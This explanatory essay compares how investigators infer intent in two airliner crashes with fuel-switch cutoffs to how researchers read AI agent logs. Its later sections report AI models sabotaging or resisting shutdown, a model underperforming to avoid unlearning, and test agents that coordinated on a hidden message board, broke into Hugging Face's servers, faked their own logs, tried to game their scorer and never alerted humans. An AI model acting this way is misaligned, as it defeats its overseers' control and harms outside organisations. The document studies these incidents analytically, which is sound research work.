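China Eastern 5735, a Boeing 737-800 flying from Kunming to Guangzhou, crashed into a hillside in southern China on 21 March 2022, killing all 132 people on board. The Civil Aviation Administration of China (CAAC) led the investigation, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was American-built. The NTSB's laboratory in Washington read out the recorders. The NTSB sent its recorder report to a freedom of information requester on 29 April 2026 and published it two days later, according to Fear of Landing's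 *Fuel Switches in the Cutoff Position on China Eastern flight 5735* (2026). The document describes what the recorders contained, but it is not an accident report and makes no finding about the cause.

The aircraft was cruising at 29,000 feet when the fuel switches for both engines moved from "run" to "cutoff", and the engines slowed down. Malay Mail (2026), carrying a Reuters story, says the switches moved simultaneously, while Fliegerfaust's *China Eastern MU5735* (2026), a blog post, says they moved within about a second of each other. The accounts may be consistent if the recorder sampled each switch only once a second.

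A person almost certainly moved the switches. Each one locks in place until a pilot pulls it out, so a knock would not be enough to move it. John Cox, a safety consultant and retired airline pilot, told CNA that someone probably moved both deliberately, though that does not establish why. Chen and Broderick report in *NTSB Documents Shed Light On China Eastern Crash* that the NTSB's analysis did not identify a technical fault that would explain the crash.

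The autopilot disengaged at essentially the same moment, according to Fliegerfaust. This is weaker evidence than the switch movement, because an autopilot can disengage without anyone touching it, as Air France 447's did. If someone did disconnect it, that would have been a second command, and it would have allowed the aircraft to be flown by hand. The aircraft then went into a steep dive and rolled through 360 degrees.

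### The control wheel

On a 737, a pilot turns a control wheel to roll the aircraft. The FDR recorded the wheel moving back and forth during the upset. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator for the NTSB and the US aviation regulator, told CNA that a pilot who wants to roll an aircraft normally turns the wheel smoothly in one direction. He thought these movements looked like someone trying to counter the roll. He said the data had "the earmarks of a struggle in the cockpit", but that this was "not conclusive". Cox also said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the irregular movement suggested a struggle but that the evidence was not overwhelming.

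If there was a struggle, the wheel's movement is the combined effect of two people and may not resemble what either was doing. Suppose one person pushes the wheel left with a steady force of 20 units, while the other pushes it right with 0, 30, 10 and 35 units in four successive seconds. The net force is 20 left, 10 right, 10 left, then 15 right, so the trace looks erratic even though the first person's push never changed. An erratic trace therefore does not count against intent if two people may have been holding the controls, because one could have had a steady purpose while the other tried to stop him.

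Guzzetti's reasoning distinguishes a struggle from a single pilot calmly rolling the aircraft, but it does much less to distinguish a struggle from a single confused pilot. The roll inputs on Air France 447 were also erratic, and nobody was fighting the pilot flying for control at the time. Even a proven struggle would not show that the two people had opposed aims, since the Atlas Air pilots fought each other while both were trying to save the aircraft. The shape of the wheel trace fits all of these explanations, and nobody has published an estimate of how often each would produce it.

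The fuel switches make it more plausible that the pilots had opposed aims than the wheel movements do alone. On Atlas Air 3591, an accidental mode change and an illusion explain how two pilots came to push in opposite directions. It is harder to think of a misunderstanding that would lead someone to shut down both engines in cruise. But Tony Stanton, an Australian aviation consultant quoted in *Flight data bolsters claim China Eastern plane was deliberately crashed in 2022* (Regan, 2026), says the released data do not prove motive, intent or who moved the switches. He also says that control movements during an extreme upset need to be read together with the voice recording and the state of the aircraft. That seems right, because almost anyone would turn the wheel hard if the aircraft were already rolling fast.

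### A recording that ends at 26,000 feet

The FDR stopped at about 26,000 feet, while the aircraft was still descending. On this 737 it was powered by engine-driven generators and had no backup battery, so cutting off the fuel also ended the recording, whether or not anyone intended it to.

The missing data limit what the fuel switches can show about persistence. David Soucie, an aviation safety analyst for CNN, argues in Regan's article that pilots who had cut the fuel by mistake would have tried to turn it back on, and that the data show no such attempt. Fear of Landing reports that the NTSB plotted the last 90 seconds of data and that the traces are flat for the first 60, so the recorder covers only about half a minute after the upset began. A crew could reach for the switches in that time, so the fact that the switches stayed at cutoff is some evidence against a simple mistake. But in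 a struggle, someone who wanted to restore the fuel might have been unable to reach the switches, and someone could have moved them back after the recording ended.

CNA reports that the aircraft appeared to recover from its dive before it hit the hillside. The FDR had stopped recording before this apparent recovery, so its data cannot show whether a person raised the nose.

The voice recorder probably has the best evidence of how many people were at the controls and what they intended. Its battery can keep it running for at least ten minutes after the generators stop, according to Hindustan Times' *China's 2022 plane crash detail brings lens back on fuel switch*. The NTSB recovered four audio recordings from the damaged unit, sent them to the CAAC and kept no copies. The CAAC has not published their contents.

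It is also unclear who moved the controls. In 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that American officials were focusing on a pilot's actions, but that someone else might have broken into the cockpit. The CAAC has denied that the crash was intentional. In its last public statement, in March 2024, it repeated that it had found no problems with the aircraft, the crew or the weather. That is hard to reconcile with two fuel switches moving to cutoff in cruise, and the CAAC has not explained the apparent conflict.

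### Air India 171: three seconds after take-off

Air India 171, a Boeing 787-8 bound for London Gatwick, crashed in Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, 32 seconds after liftoff. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground. India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a preliminary report a month later.

According to the preliminary report, both fuel switches on Air India 171 went from "run" to "cutoff" about three seconds after liftoff. Financial Express' *AI 171 crash anniversary* (2026) notes a one-second gap between them. Both engines lost fuel. The switches later returned to "run" and both engines began to relight, but the aircraft was too low to recover and crashed 29 seconds after the cutoff.

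For each fuel switch on Air India 171, the FDR data show only when it moved to cutoff and when it returned, because the switch has just two positions. A calm pilot, a panicking pilot and an electrical fault might all produce the same two times. Sidestick and control wheel movements are recorded as a series of positions, which an analyst can classify as smooth or erratic.

The timing of the cutoff does little to identify its cause. The one-second gap is consistent with one hand moving from the first switch to the second, but also with a fault reaching two circuits in turn. The cutoff came just after take-off, which left almost no height to recover. A pilot who wanted to crash might choose that moment, but a crew busy with other controls could also make a slip then, and vibration and changing electrical loads might expose a fault.

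The return to "run" is better evidence of intent, because it suggests that somebody wanted to restart the engines, but it does not show who. The correction would be strong evidence of a mistake if the same pilot had cut off the fuel and restored it, but it would be little help in judging the first pilot's intent if the other pilot had restored it. Both cases assume that a pilot cut off the fuel, which the AAIB has not established.

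### One question and one denial

The CVR recorded one pilot asking the other why he had cut off the fuel. The other answered that he had not. The AAIB's preliminary report did not identify the speakers, as National Herald's *Air India crash inquiry enters second year as key questions remain unanswered* (2026) points out.

The exchange suggests that at least one pilot noticed the cutoff and was surprised by it, or wanted to appear surprised. The denial does little to show which explanation is right. A pilot who had not touched the switches, or had moved them without realising, would deny moving them, and one who had moved them on purpose might too. Identifying the voices would help establish what each man claimed, but would not settle whether the claims were true.

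Some accounts overstate the denial. ABC Color's *La India prevé concluir en un mes la investigación del accidente* (2026) states that the recording showed that the pilots had not touched the switches, but a recording of one pilot's denial cannot establish that. The question that prompted the denial cannot identify a culprit either.

### Did a hand move the switches?

Investigators of LAM 470 and Germanwings 9525 were satisfied that a person had operated the controls, so the remaining dispute was about that person's purpose. On Air India 171, whether a person operated the controls is still in dispute. The Indian Express' *Air India crash probe still on* (2026) describes two main theories, that a pilot moved the switches and that a major electrical or systems failure caused the cutoff. The second has support among Indian pilots, some safety experts and a few Boeing whistleblowers.

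The 787's fuel switches have the same kind of lock as the 737's, so a pilot has to lift each switch before moving it. If the lock were broken, a knock or vibration could move the switch. On 29 July 2026, India's junior aviation minister told Parliament that a detailed examination of the fuel control switch, including its locking mechanism, had "found no abnormality". The whole thrust control module was still being examined, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026).

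It is not entirely clear which aircraft's switch the minister meant. IANS says the switch came from the crashed aircraft, but it also says India's aviation regulator ordered the tests as part of continuing airworthiness checks, after a grounding in February 2026. That sounds more like a check on aircraft still in service than an examination of wreckage. If the tests covered a different aircraft, they are only indirect evidence about the crashed one.

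Even if the switch did come from the crashed aircraft, a working lock is mainly evidence against an accidental knock. A pilot could still have lifted and moved the switches while meaning to do something else, or an electrical fault could have sent the engines a cutoff signal without anyone moving the switches. The finding therefore doesn't show whether anyone cut off the fuel deliberately.

### The objections of the pilots and the family

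The Federation of Indian Pilots argues that the inquiry has concentrated too much on the crew. On 30 November 2026 it asked the AAIB to review the aircraft's whole technical history, particularly a serious electrical incident in January 2022. In its letter, reported by The New Indian Express (2026), the federation asks whether anyone identified the cause of extensive fire damage to one of the aircraft's power distribution panels. It says it is not suggesting that the incident caused the crash.

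That restraint is appropriate, because an old electrical fault does not by itself explain the switch record. To explain it, a fault would have to be able to cut off both engines a second apart and still be consistent with the later return to "run". The federation has a good case for checking whether such a fault exists before anyone interprets the pilots' behaviour, but the reports of its letter do not describe one.

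The captain's father, Pushkar Raj Sabharwal, has asked India's Supreme Court to order an independent inquiry. He says that AAIB officials visited his home and implied that his son, Sumeet Sabharwal, had cut off the fuel. According to ABC Color, the court has said that the preliminary report insinuates nothing against the captain. That description is fair, since the report names neither speaker and gives no reason for the cutoff, but it does not settle what the officials said at the father's home.

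The AAIB told the court in July 2026 that it had prepared a transcript of the CVR and carried out a psychological autopsy, a reconstruction of a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews (Reuters, 2026). A psychological autopsy is normal when pilot action is a possibility, and it does not imply that the AAIB has reached a conclusion. Its findings could change the starting odds of a deliberate act, but they could not show whether someone moved the switches.

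### No final report yet

The AAIB had not published its final report by 30 November 2026, more than 17 months after the crash. Under international rules, investigators should publish one within a year where possible, or otherwise issue an interim statement on each anniversary. The AAIB issued an interim statement on 12 June 2026, according to News On AIR's *AAIB says, final report on AI-171 crash will be released upon completion* (2026). In July, it told the Supreme Court that it expected to have a draft around October and would send it to the other participating countries for comment. In November, the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was in its final stages.

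Much of the delay is due to the engine examination, which could show whether the engines were healthy when the fuel stopped and how far each had got in restarting. The memory in the engine-control computers may be more useful for the dispute over the switches. According to Financial Express, the FDR shows that a cutoff signal occurred, while those computers keep a separate record that might indicate where the signal came from and whether its path is consistent with someone moving the switch.

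## AI shutdown experiments: resistance or unclear instructions

An AI agent's action log contains the equivalent of both the flight data recorder (FDR) and the cockpit voice recorder (CVR). It starts with the agent's instructions, then lists in order everything the agent wrote, every tool call (a command the agent sends to a computer or another program) and every result. The tool calls and results correspond to the FDR because they show what the agent did and what happened next. The agent's messages and chain of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before or between actions) correspond to the CVR.

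A full log contains the exact text that the agent received, whereas the BEA had to reconstruct what Air France 447's pilot flying could see on his display. But OpenAI does not show users the chain of thought of its reasoning models, so an outside investigator studying one of them has the equivalent of a flight data recorder and only part of a cockpit voice recorder. Even when the chain of thought is available, it may not reliably show what produced an action.

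In 2025, two research teams studied AI agents that interfered with their own shutdown and asked whether the agents were resisting or had unclear instructions. Unlike crash investigators, the researchers could change the instructions and run the same agent again.

### A maths test with a shutdown notice

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave AI models simple maths problems on a computer that they controlled by typing commands. A model ran a command to get each problem and had to submit its answers at the end. Partway through, a notice warned that the computer was about to shut down. The model could finish only by interfering with the shutdown program.

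*Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o3, then the company's most capable model, interfered with shutdown in 79 of the first 100 runs. Three of OpenAI's reasoning models still interfered in some runs after Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied with that instruction. Grok 3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus never interfered, whether or not they were given it.

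Some commenters objected that the models had two instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and could not obey both. Palisade responded with four more explicit wordings, all of which told the model to allow the shutdown even if it had not finished. The strongest added that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer wording reduced the interference, but OpenAI's models often interfered anyway. One of them, codex-mini, did so in 47% of runs even when told to allow the shutdown with the task unfinished.

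That 47% is not directly comparable with the earlier results, because Palisade had also made small changes to the set-up that increased interference. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, had the largest effect. OpenAI trains its models to rank developers' instructions above users', so the move should have reduced interference. Palisade could not explain why it increased it instead.

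Palisade also looked for signs of a survival drive. Every model tested interfered substantially more when told that it would "never run again" after the shutdown. A survival drive would have this effect, but Palisade thought the warning so unrealistic that the models probably inferred it was fiction. When the researchers asked models to explain their actions, many cited the unfinished task. One claimed to have followed a developer's instruction to override the shutdown, when its instructions had been the opposite. These explanations came after the event, so as evidence they are closer to a witness interview than to a cockpit voice recording.

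### What Google DeepMind changed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, re-examined the behaviour in July 2025 in a close copy of Palisade's environment. They worked mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose chain of thought they could read. The table gives their results from *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, with 1,000 runs per condition.

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
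|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions, and the model should keep requesting the next problem | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, and the shutdown request comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

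Changing the first user message raised compliance from 84% to 100%. The researchers stated that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, and they told the model to keep requesting the next problem, the step that triggered the shutdown. Before the change, Gemini had sometimes made no request because, in its reasoning, doing nothing was the way to accept a shutdown. With the revised message, o3 and o4-mini also made no attempt to avoid shutdown in tests of 500 runs.

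The chain of thought supported the same explanation. Whenever Gemini failed to comply despite the advance warning, its reasoning mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that uncertainty about which of two instructions took priority explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. They did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but thought the environment was too sensitive to wording to measure one.

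The 84% differs from Palisade's finding that Gemini always complied when instructed to, largely because the teams counted different things. Palisade counted only successful interference, while Google DeepMind counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem, including saving answers or looking through files. The remaining 16% is therefore not a rate of sabotage, and may even include runs in which the model did nothing because it was trying to comply.

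### How much the wording explains

The two teams disagree less than it may seem. In the comments on *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, a Palisade researcher called a survival drive "merely one hypothesis" and wrote that the team mostly did not find it a good explanation. The teams still disagree about how much of the behaviour clear instructions remove. When Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clarified prompts in its own environment, they worked less well than DeepMind's prompts.

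Palisade's later paper covered thirteen models in more than 100,000 runs, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a study of the legal governance of stop commands. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the resistance rates for the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. With no instruction to allow the shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's message reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When told that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

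Thorstad objects that this is one study of one task, that nothing harmful was at stake, and that most of the problems came from a single model. Those are good reasons not to generalise. But the 67% is hard to explain by unclear instructions alone, because an instruction to allow the shutdown even at the cost of the task leaves little room for misunderstanding. Grok 4 may have interpreted the instruction correctly but given the task more weight, until a stronger instruction outweighed the task.

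A small replication on another model supports Google DeepMind's result. BlueDot's *Shutdown Resistance Revisited* describes a one-week project that ran Palisade's code on o4-mini. With Palisade's wording in the system prompt, the model interfered with shutdown in about 15% of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of Palisade's 1,000 runs. With prompts modelled on Google DeepMind's, it interfered in none of 100 runs.

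Commenters on *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argued about whether the original instructions were unclear. One asked whether a person taking a maths quiz would try to hide their pen after being told to let someone take it. One of the researchers replied that an escape room was a better comparison. If a player reaches for a key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, the player may well assume the announcement is part of the puzzle.

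Another commenter thought it mattered little whether a model resisted shutdown to finish a task or to survive. Shutdown gets in the way of almost any task, the commenter argued, so an agent that resists it to finish maths problems could also resist it during other tasks, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut. The counter-argument was that further instructions can restrain a goal that came from instructions, but might not restrain one that a model carries from task to task. Both sides accept that an agent can interfere with shutdown on purpose without wanting to survive for its own sake.

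### The re-run test

A re-run test repeats an AI agent's task with one condition changed, to see whether the behaviour changes. The agent can start from the same text a thousand times with no memory of previous attempts. Crash investigators cannot re-run a pilot's decisions this way. The simulator replay of LAM 470, for example, repeated only the pilot's inputs.

In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues recommend reading the chain of thought first to find possible explanations, then changing the prompt or environment to test them. Each explanation should predict the effect of a change. If Gemini was unsure which instruction took priority, telling it should have restored compliance, and it did. A strong drive to survive should have made Gemini comply less when threatened with being wiped and replaced, but the threat did not reduce compliance.

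The published rates can also provide the denominator of the likelihood ratio, which was missing for the pilots. Suppose a log shows that Gemini did something other than request the next problem after the shutdown notice. Suppose also that an agent determined to avoid shutdown would always do this, and that confusion caused every lapse in Google DeepMind's runs.

- **With no advance instruction**, 93% of runs contained a lapse. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.93, or about 1.1, so the lapse is almost worthless as evidence of intent.
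- **With an instruction to comply**, 16% did. The ratio is 1 divided by 0.16, or about 6.
- **With the clarified instruction**, none of 1,000 did. The true rate may not be exactly zero, so the ratio needs an upper limit for it.

If the true rate of lapses is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent runs is

$$P(0 \text{ lapses}) = (1-p)^n$$

For 1,000 runs, this falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. With 0.3% as the upper limit, the ratio is at least 1/0.003, or about 330. The same action is therefore far stronger evidence of intent under the clarified wording than under the original.

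Both assumptions are rough. The ratios should be higher if some of the lapses were deliberate, because confusion was then rarer than these rates suggest, and lower if a determined agent sometimes complied to avoid suspicion. The number of runs also limits precision, since BlueDot's 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

### Newer models and a way to check the request

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models with a different set-up in *ShutdownMod*. They cut logs of software work at chosen points, inserted a request to stop and recorded the model's response. In the main experiment, the model could ask for a signature check to confirm that the request came from an authorised operator. Over 63,000 tests, the average rate of non-compliance was 0.8% on one set of coding tasks, 3.6% on one set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recorded sessions with real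 developers.

The researchers also ran the coding and command-line tasks with requests that had no named operator, no signature and no way to check them. On the command-line tasks, non-compliance rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Anthropic's Fable 5. An agent that cannot check a request has some reason to distrust it, because an outsider could have planted the text. When the researchers planted fake requests in files and query results, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32 and Fable 5 obeyed one. Fable 5's refusals of unsigned requests therefore look more like caution than resistance. Caution doesn't explain DeepSeek V4 Pro's non-compliance on the command-line tasks, which was 8.5% with the check and 6.7% without it.

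Some models did not stop even after receiving confirmation that the request was genuine. Kimi K3, for example, postponed a confirmed shutdown because it had completed a fix but not submitted it, which resembles the concern about unfinished work in Gemini's reasoning. Other failures look more like slips. Among the non-compliant responses in the developer sessions whose stated reasons the researchers classified, 18.5% were cases where the model agreed to stop but selected the option to defer. A count of non-compliance alone would not distinguish these from refusals.

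### Changes that alter more than one thing

Google DeepMind's clarified message stated that shutdown came first and also told the models how to shut themselves down. Rajamanoharan and Nanda emphasise the first change, while Thorstad emphasises the second. The published rates don't separate the effects of the two changes because both were made together, so testing each one separately would help. BlueDot's replication doesn't separate them either, because it changed the system prompt, the user's message and the question text at once.

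*How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives* describes a more serious example of this problem. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 took an arithmetic test after reading that any model scoring above 50% would undergo "unlearning" instead of being released. It scored 50% or less in 59.3% of runs, although it could have scored nearly 100%. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the user wanted a low score. When the researchers removed a sentence that encouraged this reading and made other changes, the rate fell to 6.5% in one version and 4.2% in another. They concluded that confusion entirely explained the low scores.

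That conclusion seems too strong. The researchers had also made the document longer. In one version they marked the passage about consequences as something models should ignore, and in the other they moved it to a change log at the bottom. If R1 had been trying to avoid unlearning, making the threat less prominent could also have raised its scores.

A change with no effect can also mislead. Singh and colleagues asked a model to improve a funding email for a company in Myanmar whose product was used for surveillance, and in many runs the model told investors about the surveillance. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference at first, but it produced a notable drop in disclosure after the researchers had removed several stronger reasons to disclose. The country did matter, but the other reasons had been enough to prompt disclosure without it.

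Even a well-designed re-run measures a tendency and may not explain a particular action. When instructed to comply, Gemini did so in 84% of runs, though the text was identical each time. An investigator with a single incident log can use re-runs to learn how often such an act occurs under those conditions, but still has to infer why it occurred that time.

### When the model suspects a test

In its reasoning, Gemini often considered that the shutdown notice might be part of the challenge. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant runs with no advance instruction and in 89% of those with the instruction to comply, but non-compliance was much rarer with the instruction. Per 1,000 runs, non-compliant runs with this suspicion fell from about 310 to 140, while those without it fell from about 620 to 20. The instruction therefore nearly eliminated non-compliance in which Gemini did not question the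 notice. These figures are approximate because Gemini itself classified the reasoning and people checked only a sample.

The model may have suspected that the experiment was a puzzle, which makes it harder to predict what it would do in a real shutdown. The clarified message may have worked because it told the model what the puzzle was. If so, it would make no difference to an agent that had never suspected a puzzle. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) raises a related concern about two other self-preservation experiments, whose conspicuous scenarios may have triggered the behaviour.

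Models do not always behave differently when they suspect a test. Singh and colleagues distinguish a model that detects an artificial setting from one that also infers what the test measures and adjusts its behaviour. In their funding-email experiment, the model behaved almost identically whether or not its reasoning mentioned a test.

Using real work as the setting may make a test harder to recognize. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to judge how likely each transcript was to be a test. The developer sessions with a shutdown request scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 for transcripts of real use, while the other two sets of tasks scored about 0.95 and 0.98. But the models under test may have noticed different clues than the judges did.

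## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

The shutdown experiments put nothing at risk outside the laboratory, but in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass a cybersecurity test. Their chains of thought show that they often recognised the attack as outside their task, so a misread instruction is a poor explanation for it. But they were badly mistaken about how the test would be scored, and that gave them much of their reason to attack.

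*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did and why. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Both organisations published the report on 26 August, but it describes a single investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published the same day, gives more detail on the intrusion and on how training may have encouraged it.

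### An impossible test and a message board

The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The instructions allowed only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. But some of the flaws unintentionally could not yield the flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have this problem, and OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

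OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, closed computing environments meant to keep them apart and off the internet. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

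The agents shared a store of software packages, and some discovered they could leave messages for each other there. About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 took part in the attack.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | One agent starts the main message board |
| 9 July | Agents look for ways to fool the scorer |
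| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and shares them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The same agent finds a way to read files on a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | Another agent runs its own code on Hugging Face's servers, and the intrusion spreads |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many agents stop at once, including the main coordinators; the investigators do not know why |
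| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it.

The agents could have received full marks without attacking anyone. Within four hours, according to Greenblatt's summary of the findings (2026), they had a method that would produce the flag for any task, and OpenAI had not included a check of their transcripts, the logs of their reasoning and actions. But the agents had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the scorer would check the transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag by an unintended route. So they spent days trying to make cheating look legitimate by replacing the target programs with easier ones, altering their records or interfering with the scoring.

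The agents' mistake about the scorer was understandable, since the instructions also said that other approaches would fail. The mistake may have given them a motive for the attack, but it gave them no reason to think the attack was allowed.

### What the investigators could read

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original chains of thought. The entries make up just over 70,000 messages and files, because agents split most files into hundreds or thousands of pieces.

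OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would favour agents that attacked, even if most agents on the board had not. The set also contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI later searched for all ExploitGym transcripts from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the board and found 1,196, including some from the first set. To check the combined set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that wrote them. They traced 93 messages to the exact action that produced them and found a likely author for six more.

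The larger set is good evidence about agents that used the board, but not about the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, because agents that found the board were unusual. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks discussed there were among the 22% that no model had solved, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to take part. The share of users that attacked, 700 of 1,200, is therefore not an estimate of how often an agent with an ordinary task would attack.

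The transcripts gave approximate times for when each agent started and stopped, but not for individual actions. Wijk and colleagues estimated the action times from moments when an agent saw the time, much as crash investigators use shared events to align two recorders. When they hid known times and estimated them again, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8% were within five minutes. Near the beginning or end of a transcript, the error could reach hours, enough to make an agent seem to have read a message before it acted when it had read it afterwards.

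The investigators had six days at OpenAI, far too little time to read the transcripts themselves, so they used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. The same model had taken part in the attack. Its analysis often adopted the point of view of the agent it described, and in one case did not make clear that a change submitted to Hugging Face's code was malicious and deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but were not confident they would have caught one.

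In at least 96 of the transcripts, an agent also successfully faked part of the record of its own actions. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but better ones would be harder to find. None of the pilots in the earlier cases is known to have altered flight data in this way.

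OpenAI's report says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. That seems to conflict with the 96 transcripts, unless OpenAI means a different set of logs. The joint report is more convincing on this point because it gives specific examples.

The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions, but that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

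### Why attack Hugging Face?

Wijk and colleagues judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had AI agents label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest, between about 8 and 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. One agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
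| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The gap between 97 and 89 is too small to show which reason was the main one. When the labelling agents chose one main reason per attacker, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not check these labels in detail, and they think the two reasons often overlapped. For example, records of other attempts might contain a solution and also show how the scorer worked.

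A stronger argument for their view is that the agents could already produce the flags but had no way to make the scorer accept them. Many agents were also confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would have been of little use.

OpenAI's report instead describes the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. This explanation has some support, since many of the 100 agents were interested in solutions, but it fits the order of events less well. Some agents did not clearly know how the attack would help. The agent that first ran its own code on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that the logs of other attempts might contain something new, even if all those attempts had failed.

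On either account, the agents broke in to get a passing score. Whether they thought this was allowed matters more for judging their intent.

### Did the agents know it was off limits?

The investigators searched 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that agents knew they were doing something unintended. Agents often said so in their reasoning. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators found no agent that had concluded hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. These findings are good evidence that some agents knew. But the sample was small and came from transcripts OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion, so the investigators could not estimate from it what share of the 700 knew.

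A few agents held back. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a proposal to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). This third agent had apparently also found the credentials, so recognising one boundary did not stop it from crossing another.

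None of the agents in the transcripts alerted a human. A search of the whole set found between three and six that considered it. Some thought it was not their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

Some agents may have been confused about who had authority over them. Agents on the board gave each other assignments, which could have been taken as instructions, particularly since OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate. A few asked the board for permission before taking a risky step. Such confusion could explain why an agent thought it should help the others, but not why an agent would continue just after calling the attack out of scope. One agent that did so gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it."

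Before either report appeared, Fortune (2026) suggested that the agents may not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts contradict this for at least some of them. Fortune also quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's technical account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence supports this claim better. An agent can know that a break-in is unauthorised and go ahead without wanting to do damage, and the agents' reasoning is mostly about passing the test and helping one another. The joint report describes no agent that aimed to harm Hugging Face.

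METR (2025) found that AI systems cheated in its tests while aware that users did not want this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Like "inappropriate" in a crash report, the phrase does not specify what the agents knew.

### A real target mistaken for a practice one

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. A model may have broken into a real system because it thought the system was a practice target, though this explanation fits the Hugging Face attack poorly.

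Suppose a pilot flies a real aircraft at a mountain, believing he is in a simulator, to see when the ground proximity warning will sound. He makes every input on purpose and may even want the simulated crash, but he does not want to kill anyone. The flight data might closely resemble those from Germanwings 9525. A model asked to break into a practice network could make a similar mistake, intending the break-in but not the breach of a real organisation. Air France 447 involved a different kind of mistake, because its pilot apparently did not want the stall at all.

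That an evaluation was misconfigured establishes that the people who ran it made an error, but it does not show what the model believed. OpenAI's containment also failed, and its agents still recognised that Hugging Face was outside the test. To decide whether a model was mistaken, an investigator would need answers to three questions about each breach:

- Did the instructions describe the target as simulated, or give the model good reason to assume it was?
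- What did the model write about the target before it acted?
- What did it do after meeting signs that the target was real, such as live customer data?

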